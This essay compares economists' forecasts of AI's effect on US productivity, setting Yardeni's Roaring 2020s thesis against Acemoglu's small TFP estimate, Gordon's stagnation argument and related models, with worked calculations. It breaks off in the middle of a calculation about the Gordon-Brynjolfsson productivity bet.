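# Ed Yardeni's Roaring 2020s and the economists who expect less from AI

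## Ed Yardeni's forecast and the productivity figures it rests on

Since 2020, economists and market forecasters have disagreed about how much new technology, including artificial intelligence, will speed up American economic growth. Ed Yardeni, a Wall Street strategist, expects a decade of fast productivity growth, which he calls the Roaring 2020s after the boom of the 1920s. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates that AI will add less than 1% in total to one measure of productivity over ten years. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the inventions that most improved living standards have already been made. Others have studied the productivity paradox, in which a technology is widely used but measured productivity growth stays slow. The forecasts concern different measures, periods and causes of growth, so Yardeni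 and Acemoglu could both be right.

Yardeni is president of Yardeni Research, which sells economic and market analysis to investors. He was previously a chief strategist on Wall Street and an economist at the New York Fed and the US Treasury, according to The Reformed Broker's *The Roaring 2020's* (2020). He has long been interested in productivity, and counts 201 uses of the word in his 2018 professional autobiography.

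### Labor productivity, TFP and capital deepening

Yardeni forecasts labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Acemoglu estimates total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. The gap between the two measures comes mostly from capital deepening, which is an increase in capital per hour worked. When workers have more machines, software or buildings, their output per hour rises even if nobody has found a better way to use them.

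Take a bakery that makes 10 loaves for every hour of work. The owner buys ovens, and capital per hour rises by 9%. If capital earns a third of the bakery's income, the standard method credits the ovens with a third of that 9%, or 3% more bread per hour. Suppose output per hour in fact rises by 5%, to 10.5 loaves. The remaining 2% is TFP growth, which might come from a better layout or a better recipe. As a formula, with workers' skills held fixed:

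growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

5% ≈ 2% + (⅓ × 9%)

A country that fills up with data centers can therefore post good labor productivity figures with little growth in TFP.

Yardeni relates productivity to the whole economy through an identity in which growth in gross domestic product (GDP) roughly equals labor productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. His example, in Yardeni Research's *2025 Was A Great Year For The Roaring 2020s* (2026), is the third quarter of 2025, when hours rose at an annual rate of 0.5% and productivity at 4.9%, so output grew at 5.4%.

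Those figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out government, farms, nonprofits and households, so the identity fits GDP only loosely. In the year to that quarter, nonfarm business output grew 3.4%, while GDP grew 2.3%. Yardeni reckons that raising productivity growth from 2% to 3% would add a full percentage point to GDP growth. The sector produces about three quarters of GDP, so three quarters of a point is probably a safer estimate.

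The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official series. Its long-run averages, rounded, look like this:

| Period | Labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | about 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3.0% |
| 2010s | 1.1% to 1.5% |

The last row is a range because authors average over different periods. An average that starts at the business peak of 2007 is about 1.5%. It includes the productivity jump of 2009 and 2010, when companies had cut staff faster than output fell and then rehired slowly. An average that starts after that jump is about 1.1%, and anyone who wants the 2020s to look like a break with the past has a reason to prefer this lower figure.

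### The thesis of August 2020

On January 6, 2020, before the pandemic reached the United States, Yardeni Research (2020) called a new Roaring '20s "a viable scenario" and warned that the Great Depression had followed the first. That August, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yardeni Research's *Another Roaring Twenties May Still Be Ahead* (2020) added the argument that "technology-enhanced productivity" would drive the boom, as it had in the 1920s.

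Yardeni's comparison with the 1920s starts from the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed as many as 50 million people and was followed by a boom. He then lists advances from around that time. Electric grids and sewers made large cities livable, and Ford's assembly line spread to other industries, including food processing. The number of registered cars rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 9 million in 1920 and 23 million in 1929. The briefing gives no productivity growth rate for either decade, so the parallel rests on the inventions and the order of events. Many of the inventions were decades old by 1920, and Gordon uses much the same list to argue that nothing since has matched them.

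Two weeks later, in Yardeni Research's *The Future Is Coming* (2020), Yardeni acknowledged that the 1920s precedent included three recessions. He also noted that industrial production doubled between January 1921 and July 1929, then fell by 54% in three years.

For the 2020s, Yardeni grouped several technologies under the acronym BRAIN: biotechnology, robotics and automation, artificial intelligence, and nanotechnology. He took the label from friends at BCA Research, another investment research firm. The argument behind it is that earlier machines replaced muscle, while the new ones do what the brain does, faster, and so suit far more kinds of work. AI was one item among many in 2020. In the August briefings, he also had hopes for messenger RNA vaccines, 3D printing, batteries, working from home and telemedicine. The number of Medicare patients using telemedicine rose from about 13,000 a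 week before the pandemic to nearly 1.7 million in the last week of April 2020.

AI became prominent in Yardeni's forecast later. In 2023 he suggested that ChatGPT's release might have launched the Roaring 2020s, as Daniel (2023) reported in *Ed Yardeni says stocks are set to soar 30%*. Independent Research Forum's *Update on the Roaring 1920's Scenario* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that October, reports that he called AI overhyped in its marketing but useful as a tool that makes experienced workers more productive.

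Yardeni expects companies to adopt these tools because workers are scarce. In a November 2024 note quoted in *'Roaring 20s' on Wall Street could extend into the 2030s* (Ma, 2024), he argued that a tight labor market, together with investment in AI, robotics and automation, would hold down the labor cost of each unit of output. As evidence of this investment, he cites the share of business capital spending that goes to information technology, software, and research and development, which reached a record 50.1% in the second quarter of 2020. Lockdowns raised the share that quarter by cutting other kinds of investment, but Yardeni still put it at over half in late 2025.

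Yardeni's argument that workers are scarce has held up less well. By his own January 2026 figures, the labor force had grown 1.8% over the year, while total hours worked stayed almost flat from April to December. Better technology or weak demand for workers could explain that pattern, but a labor shortage doesn't explain it well.

### The numbers in the forecast

Yardeni gives the most exact version of his forecast in *2026 Is Coming!* (2025), which his newsletter, Yardeni QuickTakes, excerpted from his November 24, 2025 briefing. For 2026 he expected GDP to grow 3.0%, with productivity up 2.5% and employment up 0.5%. For the rest of the decade he expected productivity to grow 3.0% to 3.5% a year and GDP 3.5% to 4.0%, which again leaves half a percentage point for growth in hours worked.

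This is a demanding forecast. Yardeni put average productivity growth over the previous three years at 2.0%, the same as his figure for the historical average. The low end of his range matches growth from 1995 to 2004, the best stretch since 1973, and the high end exceeds growth in any period in the table. When he wrote his January 2026 briefing, officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expected long-run GDP growth of only 1.8%. Subtracting the same half point for growth in hours implies productivity growth of around 1.3%.

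According to the summary of his October 2025 talk, Yardeni expected AI to lift productivity growth "toward 2–3%". A month later he forecast 3.0% to 3.5%. The November range is the fair one to judge him by, because growth that high would show that something unusual had happened, while 2% would only match the average.

The outlook also gives no separate figure for AI, only a forecast of total growth in output per hour. If robots, remote work and a great deal of new equipment brought productivity growth to 3%, Yardeni would be right even if AI contributed as little as Acemoglu calculates.

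### From productivity to wages and profits

Productivity affects the rest of Yardeni's forecast through unit labor cost, which is what an employer pays in wages and benefits for each unit of output. It falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. In the third quarter of 2025, hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.9% and productivity at 4.9%, and unit labor costs fell by 1.9%. Companies whose costs are falling have less reason to raise prices. Pay can then rise faster than prices, which increases real wages, and profit margins widen too. "This Roaring 2020s story is basically productivity based," Yardeni told an audience in Toronto in October 2026, according to Financial Independence Hub's *Ed Yardeni's market outlook* (2026), a sponsored recap by Hamilton ETFs, the fund company that hosted the event.

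Each step is standard economics, but workers and shareholders have to divide the same gain. If profit margins widen, workers' share of income will normally shrink, and real pay will grow more slowly than productivity. Yardeni admits that his profit forecasts depend on record margins, so they assume a split that favors shareholders.

Yardeni himself raised a related risk in January 2026, when he wrote that real wages might not rise fast enough to make up for weak employment, and that real disposable income had been flat in recent months. He answered that retiring baby boomers have $85.4 trillion in household wealth and can keep spending while incomes stagnate. But $27.4 trillion of that is in shares and mutual funds, so a bear market would hurt the consumers he is counting on, as he acknowledges.

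In February 2026 Citrini Research, a financial research firm, described an extreme version of this risk in "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from the future. In the memo, AI agents replace office workers. Companies spend the saved wages on more AI, their profit margins improve, and they cut more jobs. Well-paid households stop spending. By 2028 unemployment is at 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, is 38% below its peak. Cingari (2026) reported in *Yardeni Pushes Back On Citrini's AI Apocalypse* that software shares fell nearly 5% on the day Citrini published the memo.

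Yardeni replied the next day that AI was "augmenting workers' productivity rather than making them extinct". He added that AI models do not understand the meaning of what they produce. This is a weak argument, because an employer deciding whether to keep a position will look at the quality and price of the output. His stronger argument is that past technologies moved workers to other jobs more than they eliminated work. But in his November outlook he had already blamed the spread of AI for rising unemployment among recent graduates, so he accepted that it was replacing some workers.

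Productivity also surges in Citrini's account. Yardeni and Citrini disagree about who receives the resulting income, so a strong figure for output per hour would fit either account.

### The odds

Yardeni assigns a subjective probability to his Roaring 2020s scenario. Fortune (2024) reported it at 60% in January 2024. By November, according to Ma, he put it at 50%, with 20% on a stock market "meltup" like that of the 1990s and 30% on a crisis like those of the 1970s. In January 2026 he gave 60% to the Roaring 2020s, 20% to a meltup followed by a meltdown, and 20% to a bearish outcome.

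In May 2026, Yardeni raised his odds of the Roaring 2020s scenario from 60% to 80%. He had merged it with the meltup scenario, as Ma (2026) explained in *Market guru Yardeni sees S&P 500 hitting 8,250 this year*, and added the meltup's 20%. The bearish odds stayed at 20%. The increase doesn't reflect new evidence about productivity, and the merger made the scenario easier to satisfy, since a speculative surge in share prices now counts as part of it.

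By September the odds were down to 70% in Yardeni's *Investors Curbing Their Enthusiasm As Less FOMO Offsets More FEMO* (2026). He was worried about renewed war in the Middle East, oil prices, rising bond yields, a political backlash against AI, and the Federal Reserve raising interest rates. None of these worries is about output per hour. Ten months earlier he had expected a rate cut in 2026 and thought inflation might fall to the Fed's 2% target. If the meltup still accounts for 20 of the 70 points, the original scenario is back at 50%, where it stood in November 2024.

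Yardeni's percentages apply to a combination of productivity-led growth with low inflation, no recession before the decade ends, and high share prices, so they can't be read as his probability that productivity will grow at 3.0% to 3.5%. The economy could also avoid a recession for reasons other than productivity, and in Toronto Yardeni acknowledged that heavy government spending and borrowing explained part of its resilience.

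### Why 10,000 on the S&P 500 is a separate forecast

Yardeni's best-known number is his target of 10,000 for the S&P 500 by the end of 2029, up from 3,230 at the end of 2019. To get it, he multiplies forward earnings, the profit per share that analysts expect for the coming year, by the forward price-earnings ratio, or P/E, which is how many dollars investors will pay for each dollar of that profit. In November 2025 he forecast earnings rising from $268 per share that year to $450 in 2029 and assumed a P/E between 18 and 22. This gave a range of 9,000 to 11,000 for the index, and he took the midpoint. The range implies expected earnings of $500 per share for 2030, the figure he published a year later in *2028 Should Be A Good Year* (2026).

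Productivity affects the earnings half of this calculation, through sales and margins. The P/E is an assumption about investors, and lowering it from 22 to 18 takes 2,000 points off the index without any change in the economy. In September 2026, Yardeni cut his target for the end of that year from 8,400 to 7,900 but kept forward earnings at $425. The whole cut came from the P/E, which fell from the 19.8 implied by the old target to 18.6.

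Yardeni's early notes show that his productivity thesis does little to determine a forecast for the S&P 500. In August 2020, when he was already making the productivity argument, he extended the index's 6% annual trend and got 4,320 for the end of 2030. He called that "not exactly the Roaring '20s" and found it hard to imagine share prices repeating their gains of the 1920s.

Earnings are an unreliable guide to productivity during an investment boom. In *AI Buildout Is Stimulating The Economy* (August 2026), Yardeni reported that forward earnings in the information technology sector were up 81.9% in a year, against 36.0% for the whole index. Much of the AI-related profit comes from selling chips and equipment to companies that are building data centers. The sellers book that profit on delivery, whether or not the buyers ever get more output per hour from what they bought. Reported profits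 for the second quarter of 2026 also included large paper gains on investments, and Yardeni noted that without those gains, the 50.8% rise in earnings per share would have been about half as large.

The S&P 500 fell 11.6% from its record on October 6, 2026, to November 20, and semiconductor shares dropped 11.7% in November. In *Tug-of-War* (2026), Yardeni called the sell-off an "AI Panic Attack" that the fundamentals did not justify. By December 1 the index had risen 7.1% from its low.

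A week before that, in *A Thanksgiving Serving Of Economic Optimism* (2026), he had taken the fear behind the selling more seriously. Investors seemed to expect the AI buildout to end in a recession, and he called that "a plausible concern", since falling P/Es have often come before recessions. He still expected a correction rather than a bear market, arguing that investors had wrongly feared a recession in 2018 and again in 2020. The 2020 example is a bad one because the United States did have a two-month recession that year, as he noted in his own November 2025 outlook.

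Neither the rise nor the fall in share prices measures productivity, but the fall could still affect Yardeni's forecast through financing. If investors stop paying for data centers, capital per hour worked will grow more slowly, and Yardeni's measure, unlike Acemoglu's, depends directly on capital per hour.

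## Daron Acemoglu's estimate and the dispute over its inputs

Acemoglu gives investment a much smaller role. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI will lower the cost of the tasks people use it for, then adds up those savings across the economy. He finds that total factor productivity (TFP) will rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

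### From cost savings to TFP

The calculation rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It holds that when an activity becomes cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by the percentage cost saving times the activity's share of the economy. If trucking makes up 2% of the economy and its costs fall by 10%, productivity rises by 0.2%. The drivers, fuel and trucks that the industry no longer needs can produce something else, and their market price measures the value of what they can produce. The theorem assumes competitive markets and is exact only for small changes.

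To apply it, Acemoglu needs to know how much of the economy AI will affect. He puts exposed tasks, those that AI could perform or speed up, at 20% of the economy. But companies won't find AI worth paying for in all of these tasks. A study of computer vision found that, at current costs, using it would be worth the money in 23% of the tasks suited to it, and Acemoglu uses that figure for AI in general. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

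He then assumes that AI cuts labor costs on those tasks by 27%. This is the average of two experiments from 2023, one with professionals doing writing tasks (40%) and one with customer service agents (14%). Labor accounts for 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks, and the rest goes to things like equipment and buildings, which AI does not make cheaper. On a task that costs $100, AI therefore saves 27% of $53.50, or about $14.45. The whole calculation is:

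TFP gain ≈ 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects smaller savings in harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, where the right decision depends on context and there may be no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. He estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.56% over the decade, with the top of the range assuming a large investment boom.

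Slightly different numbers, 0.71% and 0.55%, also circulate. They come from the abstract of the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The draft used 57% for labor's share of costs, and lowering that to 53.5% is enough to reduce 0.71% to 0.66%.

### Other inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put larger numbers into the formula and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They set exposed tasks at 60% of the economy, following a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require rather than task by task.

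They objected that the 23% was based on AI costing as much in ten years as it does now, although computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. At that pace, AI would be cost-effective in about half of suitable tasks within a decade. They also objected that the 23% comes from computer vision, where progress had been less spectacular than in recognizing speech or handwriting.

Finally, they raised the labor saving to 40%. They used a later and larger gain for the customer service agents and added an experiment that found a 55.8% gain for programmers. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because the programming task was so narrow.

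In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply a similar formula to three scenarios that run to 2030. Anthropic published it as a working paper through its Anthropic Institute, and Anton Korinek is the company's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper estimates, which is a reason for caution about the larger scenarios. But the paper assigns them no probabilities, and its modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

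The table gives all five sets of inputs. The annual rates are from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where AI pays or is in use | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
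| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4.6% | 30% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale. Their three values correspond to a fall in the cost of a task of 26%, 36% or 55%.

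Exposure to AI explains more of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's than any other input. The two exposure figures differ by a factor of 3.0, compared with 2.2 for the share of tasks where AI is profitable and 1.5 for the labor saving. Using 60% exposure in Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing else would raise his result from 0.66% to about 2%.

The 60% is also the hardest input for Aghion and Bunel to defend. They acknowledge that the study behind it does not give a share of GDP, and they assume that the share it does give is similar. It is a broad measure of exposure, so it includes much work where AI helps only a little, while the 40% saving comes from experiments on tasks that suited AI well. Multiplying the two assumes that AI helps as much with the rest of the exposed work as with drafting and coding. Their case against the 23% is much stronger, because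 the price of AI has fallen.

*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, its AI model. It finds that the two nearly agree on the share of tasks AI affects, and that the whole difference comes from the gain per task. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate from Claude conversations which implies that people become about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to Claude. They start their own scenarios at roughly a quarter of that gain on the log scale, in line with field trials. Starting lower is sensible, since people choose which tasks to bring there and a conversation may not show the time they spend checking the answer.

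### How much work AI does already

All three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026. Judging by work done with Claude, AI affected about 14% of the economy's tasks, and people used it in roughly 10% of the instances of those tasks. AI was therefore involved in about 1.4% of all work. To reach the 2030 values, that share would have to grow threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and twentyfold in the extreme one, all in three and a half years.

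Acemoglu's 4.6% for the mid-2030s is also about three times the mid-2026 level, and he allows much longer to reach it. With a saving of 0.30 per task, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.25% by mid-2026, which would be more than a third of his ten-year total after about two years. If AI use keeps growing at anything like this pace, his estimate will be too low.

The 10% figure is partly a judgment, however. In late 2025, a Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only some of their work. If the true figure were 5%, the estimated gain would be half as large.

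### Converting Yardeni's forecast into TFP

Yardeni forecasts labor productivity, so his numbers must be converted before they can be compared with Acemoglu's. The conversion here is a rough calculation and does not come from any of these economists.

Going from 2% growth to Yardeni's 3.0% to 3.5% takes an extra 1.0 to 1.5 points a year. Suppose that capital grows in step with output and that labor earns 60% of income. Capital deepening then supplies 40% of the extra growth and TFP has to supply the other 60%:

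0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 points of TFP a year

0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 points of TFP a year

Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 falls inside this range. Acemoglu's 0.07 is about a tenth of what Yardeni needs. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, supports the conversion. It gives estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for AI's contribution to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points for its contribution to labor productivity growth, which is nearly the same ratio. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 American industries and get up to 0.9 points of TFP a year, enough to reach the top of Yardeni's range.

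Yardeni's forecast may need less TFP growth than this. When AI takes over a task completely, a company replaces wages with spending on computers, so capital grows faster than output. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the capital stock is 13.8% larger and GDP 8.3% higher than they would have been without AI, with TFP up only 3.1%. At that ratio of TFP to GDP, 0.4 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year would be enough for Yardeni's forecast.

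Yardeni doesn't credit AI with the whole acceleration. If AI supplied half of it, the simple conversion gives 0.3 to 0.45 points of TFP growth a year, which is within the OECD range but still more than four times Acemoglu's figure. If AI supplied only what Acemoglu calculates, and nothing else raised TFP growth, capital per hour would have to grow 2.3 to 3.6 points a year faster than before. Yardeni and Acemoglu can therefore both be right only if heavy investment and other technologies provide almost all of the extra growth.

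Judging by history, an acceleration this large is possible but unusual. Aghion and Bunel calculate that electricity raised annual labor productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s, and that information technology raised it in the United States by 0.8 points between 1996 and 2007. The American average would be higher if the period ended in 2004, before growth slowed.

### Acemoglu's assumptions in 2026

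The experiments behind Acemoglu's savings figure tested AI as an assistant that drafts text or suggests replies. By 2026, companies were also using AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In an interview for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu still expected TFP to rise by about 0.55% over the next decade and about 5% of tasks to be profitably automated. He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which could do nearly any mental work a person can, and he doubted that it was close. In April he had also rejected predictions of widespread automation within a few years, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*.

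One of Acemoglu's complaints, according to Lichtenberg, was that current models cannot make non-obvious connections across domains. AI's progress in mathematics only partly answers him, because proving even a very difficult theorem is an "easy" task in his terms. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones work. By the same distinction, making a personnel decision or writing a business plan is a hard task.

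Even where AI can't finish a hard task alone, a company may save money by having it write a draft for an employee to correct. Acemoglu's point about AGI therefore does little to defend his estimate. Yardeni needs at most 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel reach that range using experiments with the AI assistants of 2023. Their calculation doesn't require AGI, though their exposure figure may be too high.

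### Science and new tasks

Acemoglu's estimate covers cheaper ways of doing existing work but leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research, which could raise productivity in every industry. Korinek and colleagues include research and find that it adds little by 2030. In their model, research spending is a share of GDP, so an economy that AI has made 5% larger does 5% more research. This raises annual TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than without AI.

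This result depends on the assumption that AI automates research no faster than the rest of the economy. That may be too cautious for fields such as mathematics and software, where a computer can check much of the work. The model also leaves out some of the feedback in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, although Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* names self-improving AI systems as the likely cause of the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

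The estimate also excludes new tasks, meaning work that people could not do before. Acemoglu thinks the large gains could come from these tasks. His example in the Lichtenberg interview was podcasts, which created new demand for news instead of making newspapers cheaper to produce. But he doubts the industry is heading that way, and he warned in *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, that current incentives favor automation. His low estimate is therefore partly a prediction about what AI companies will choose to build, which experiments on existing tasks can't test.

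### How slow tasks limit growth

Economists who expect AI to become very capable may still forecast modest growth, because most products depend on many tasks and the slowest ones hold back the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, call these slow tasks weak links. As AI makes one task cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, and further improvements to it matter less.

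If an activity that makes up 2% of the economy became free but could not substitute for anything else, output would rise by only about 2%. With the degree of substitution that Korinek and colleagues assume, the gain would be about 4%. Hulten's theorem does not account for this limit when cost savings are very large, because it keeps the activity's share of the economy fixed.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this idea to study past and future growth in *Past Automation and Future AI*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in November. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In their March draft, machines had improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers had. Automation raises growth mainly by shifting work to machines that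 keep improving quickly.

Their forecasts vary widely with the speed of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites one result in which AI raises output 4% by 2040. That is about 0.3 points a year over 14 years, nearly twice the top of Acemoglu's GDP range but well short of what Yardeni's forecast requires. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

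Weak links therefore delay fast growth but don't rule it out. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. If he is right, impressive results in coding or mathematics are a poor guide to growth in the next few years, since construction, medical care and management decisions would still take as long as they did before.

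The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider double-digit growth in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a summary of their September 2026 essay. The essay responds to predictions such as that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Imas point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Their argument is a strong objection to the extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to 2030, but it has little bearing on Yardeni, who expects GDP growth of no more than 4%.

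## Robert Gordon's stagnation argument and the productivity paradox

Acemoglu and Jones start from what AI does to individual tasks, while Gordon starts from the history of American growth. He argues that the fastest growth came from inventions that can be made only once. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, points out that there was almost no growth before 1750, so the growth since then may be a single episode that is not guaranteed to continue.

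### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon describes three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railroads. The second, from 1870 to 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. The third began with commercial computers around 1960 and led to the internet.

In Gordon's account, the second industrial revolution did by far the most to raise living standards. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles and carried 35 tons of water over the year. Running water ended that work, a gain that could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to 550 miles an hour on the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Follow-up inventions such as air conditioning and interstate highways kept productivity growing quickly until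 about 1970, by which time Americans had put most of the main ideas to use.

Gordon supports this account with figures for output per hour in the whole economy, which grew 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972, then 1.4% until 1996. Computers and the internet raised growth to 2.5% from 1996 to 2004, but it then fell to 1.3%. He thinks the revival was short because computers had already replaced much routine clerical work by the 1980s, and businesses had largely finished moving catalogs and ordering online by 2005. After that, he argues, new products were mostly better devices for communication and entertainment.

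Gordon also estimates how much of the productivity shortfall the revival made up. If productivity had followed its 1972 to 1996 trend, an hour of work in 2012 would have produced $49.60 of output. On the 1948 to 1972 trend, it would have produced $83.20. It actually produced $53.90, so computers and the internet closed only about 13% of the gap between the two trends.

Gordon's best-known illustration is weaker evidence. He asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets, and they laugh because the answer is obvious. But the question compares ten years of inventions with one of the most useful inventions ever made. It also measures how much people would hate to lose plumbing, which has little to do with how fast output per hour is growing.

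A broader problem with Gordon's argument is that every invention happens only once. Steam power did too, and electricity still came after it. Gordon needs a reason to think that nothing comparable will follow, and his main evidence is the slow growth after 1972. He is careful about this himself, quoting the IBM president's 1943 prediction of a world market for "maybe five computers" and assuming that innovation will continue.

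### The headwinds and the 1.2% forecast

Gordon adds six "headwinds" that he expects to slow growth even if innovation continues: an aging population, stalled progress in education, inequality, globalization, the cost of environmental policy, and debt. Several have little to do with output per hour. Retiring baby boomers reduce the number of hours worked per person, and inequality affects who receives the income. His bleakest projection, that consumption per person could grow less than 0.5% a year for the bottom 99% of earners, is therefore no guide to Yardeni's forecast. Education is more relevant to productivity, because better-educated workers usually produce more per hour.

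Gordon developed the argument in his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. In an article about it for the IMF (2016), he called the hundred years after 1870 "the special century". In the book, he forecasts that output per hour will grow 1.20% a year from 2015 to 2040, according to a review by WSWS (2016). He had forecast in the NBER Reporter (2015) that GDP per person would grow only 0.9% a year over about the same period. Falling hours per person account for most of the gap between the two forecasts.

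Gordon's 1.20% forecast covers the whole economy, including government, where official statistics show little productivity growth. Yardeni's forecast excludes government. From 1996 to 2004, Gordon's measure grew 2.5% a year, while productivity in nonfarm business grew about 3.0%. Applying that ratio to his 1.2% gives a little over 1.4%, and other reasonable conversions give up to 1.6%. Gordon's forecast is therefore equivalent to roughly 1.5% on Yardeni's measure, about half of Yardeni's 3.0% to 3.5%.

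### Where Gordon and Yardeni part

Gordon and Yardeni credit much the same inventions for the earlier boom, but Yardeni thinks today's technologies reach more of the economy than those inventions did, while Gordon thinks they reach less. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), Gordon called the effect of robots and AI evolutionary, because they were replacing workers slowly and in only a minority of industries.

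He held the same view in March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and he doubted that it could automate enough tasks to matter much for the whole economy. He said this before companies were using AI agents widely, and he had worked out the full argument years before ChatGPT, so his doubts about what AI can automate don't take account of the systems available in 2026.

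Newer work supports both sides. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, expects disappointing growth because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, are more hopeful. They distinguish inventions whose effect on growth fades once everyone has them from general-purpose technologies, which spread to most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology and that it also improves the process of invention itself. This evidence supports Yardeni on how far AI will reach, but it doesn't show when the growth will come.

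Gordon's history is a problem for Yardeni's comparison with the 1920s. GDP per person grew slowly from 1906 to 1928, while electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading through American cities. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects faulty measurement. Growth then rose sharply between 1928 and 1950, though war production accounted for part of the increase. If those figures are right, the largest gains came after the Roaring Twenties.

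But Yardeni's forecast is consistent with the same history. Between 1996 and 2004, productivity grew slightly faster than it had during the 81 years that Gordon credits to the second industrial revolution. Yardeni is forecasting only to the end of the decade, so his forecast requires another short burst like that one, which could happen even if Gordon is right that nothing will match electricity.

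### The bet with Erik Brynjolfsson

Gordon has a $400 bet on productivity with Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who expects AI to speed up growth. Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm business productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The terms appear in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by a co-founder of Brynjolfsson's company. At the time, Gordon considered 1.8% ambitious, as he put average growth in the 2010s at 1.1%.

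Brynjolfsson is now well ahead. Productivity grew 2.1% a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It then grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. Adding that quarter to the previous 26 gives:

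average so far ≈ (26 × 2.1% + 3.6%) ÷ 27 ≈ 2.2% a year

This starts one quarter earlier than the bet, which probably changes the average by no more than a tenth of a point. Counting from the first quarter of 2020, 26 of the 39 quarters have passed and 13 remain. The growth that Brynjolfsson needs from here is:

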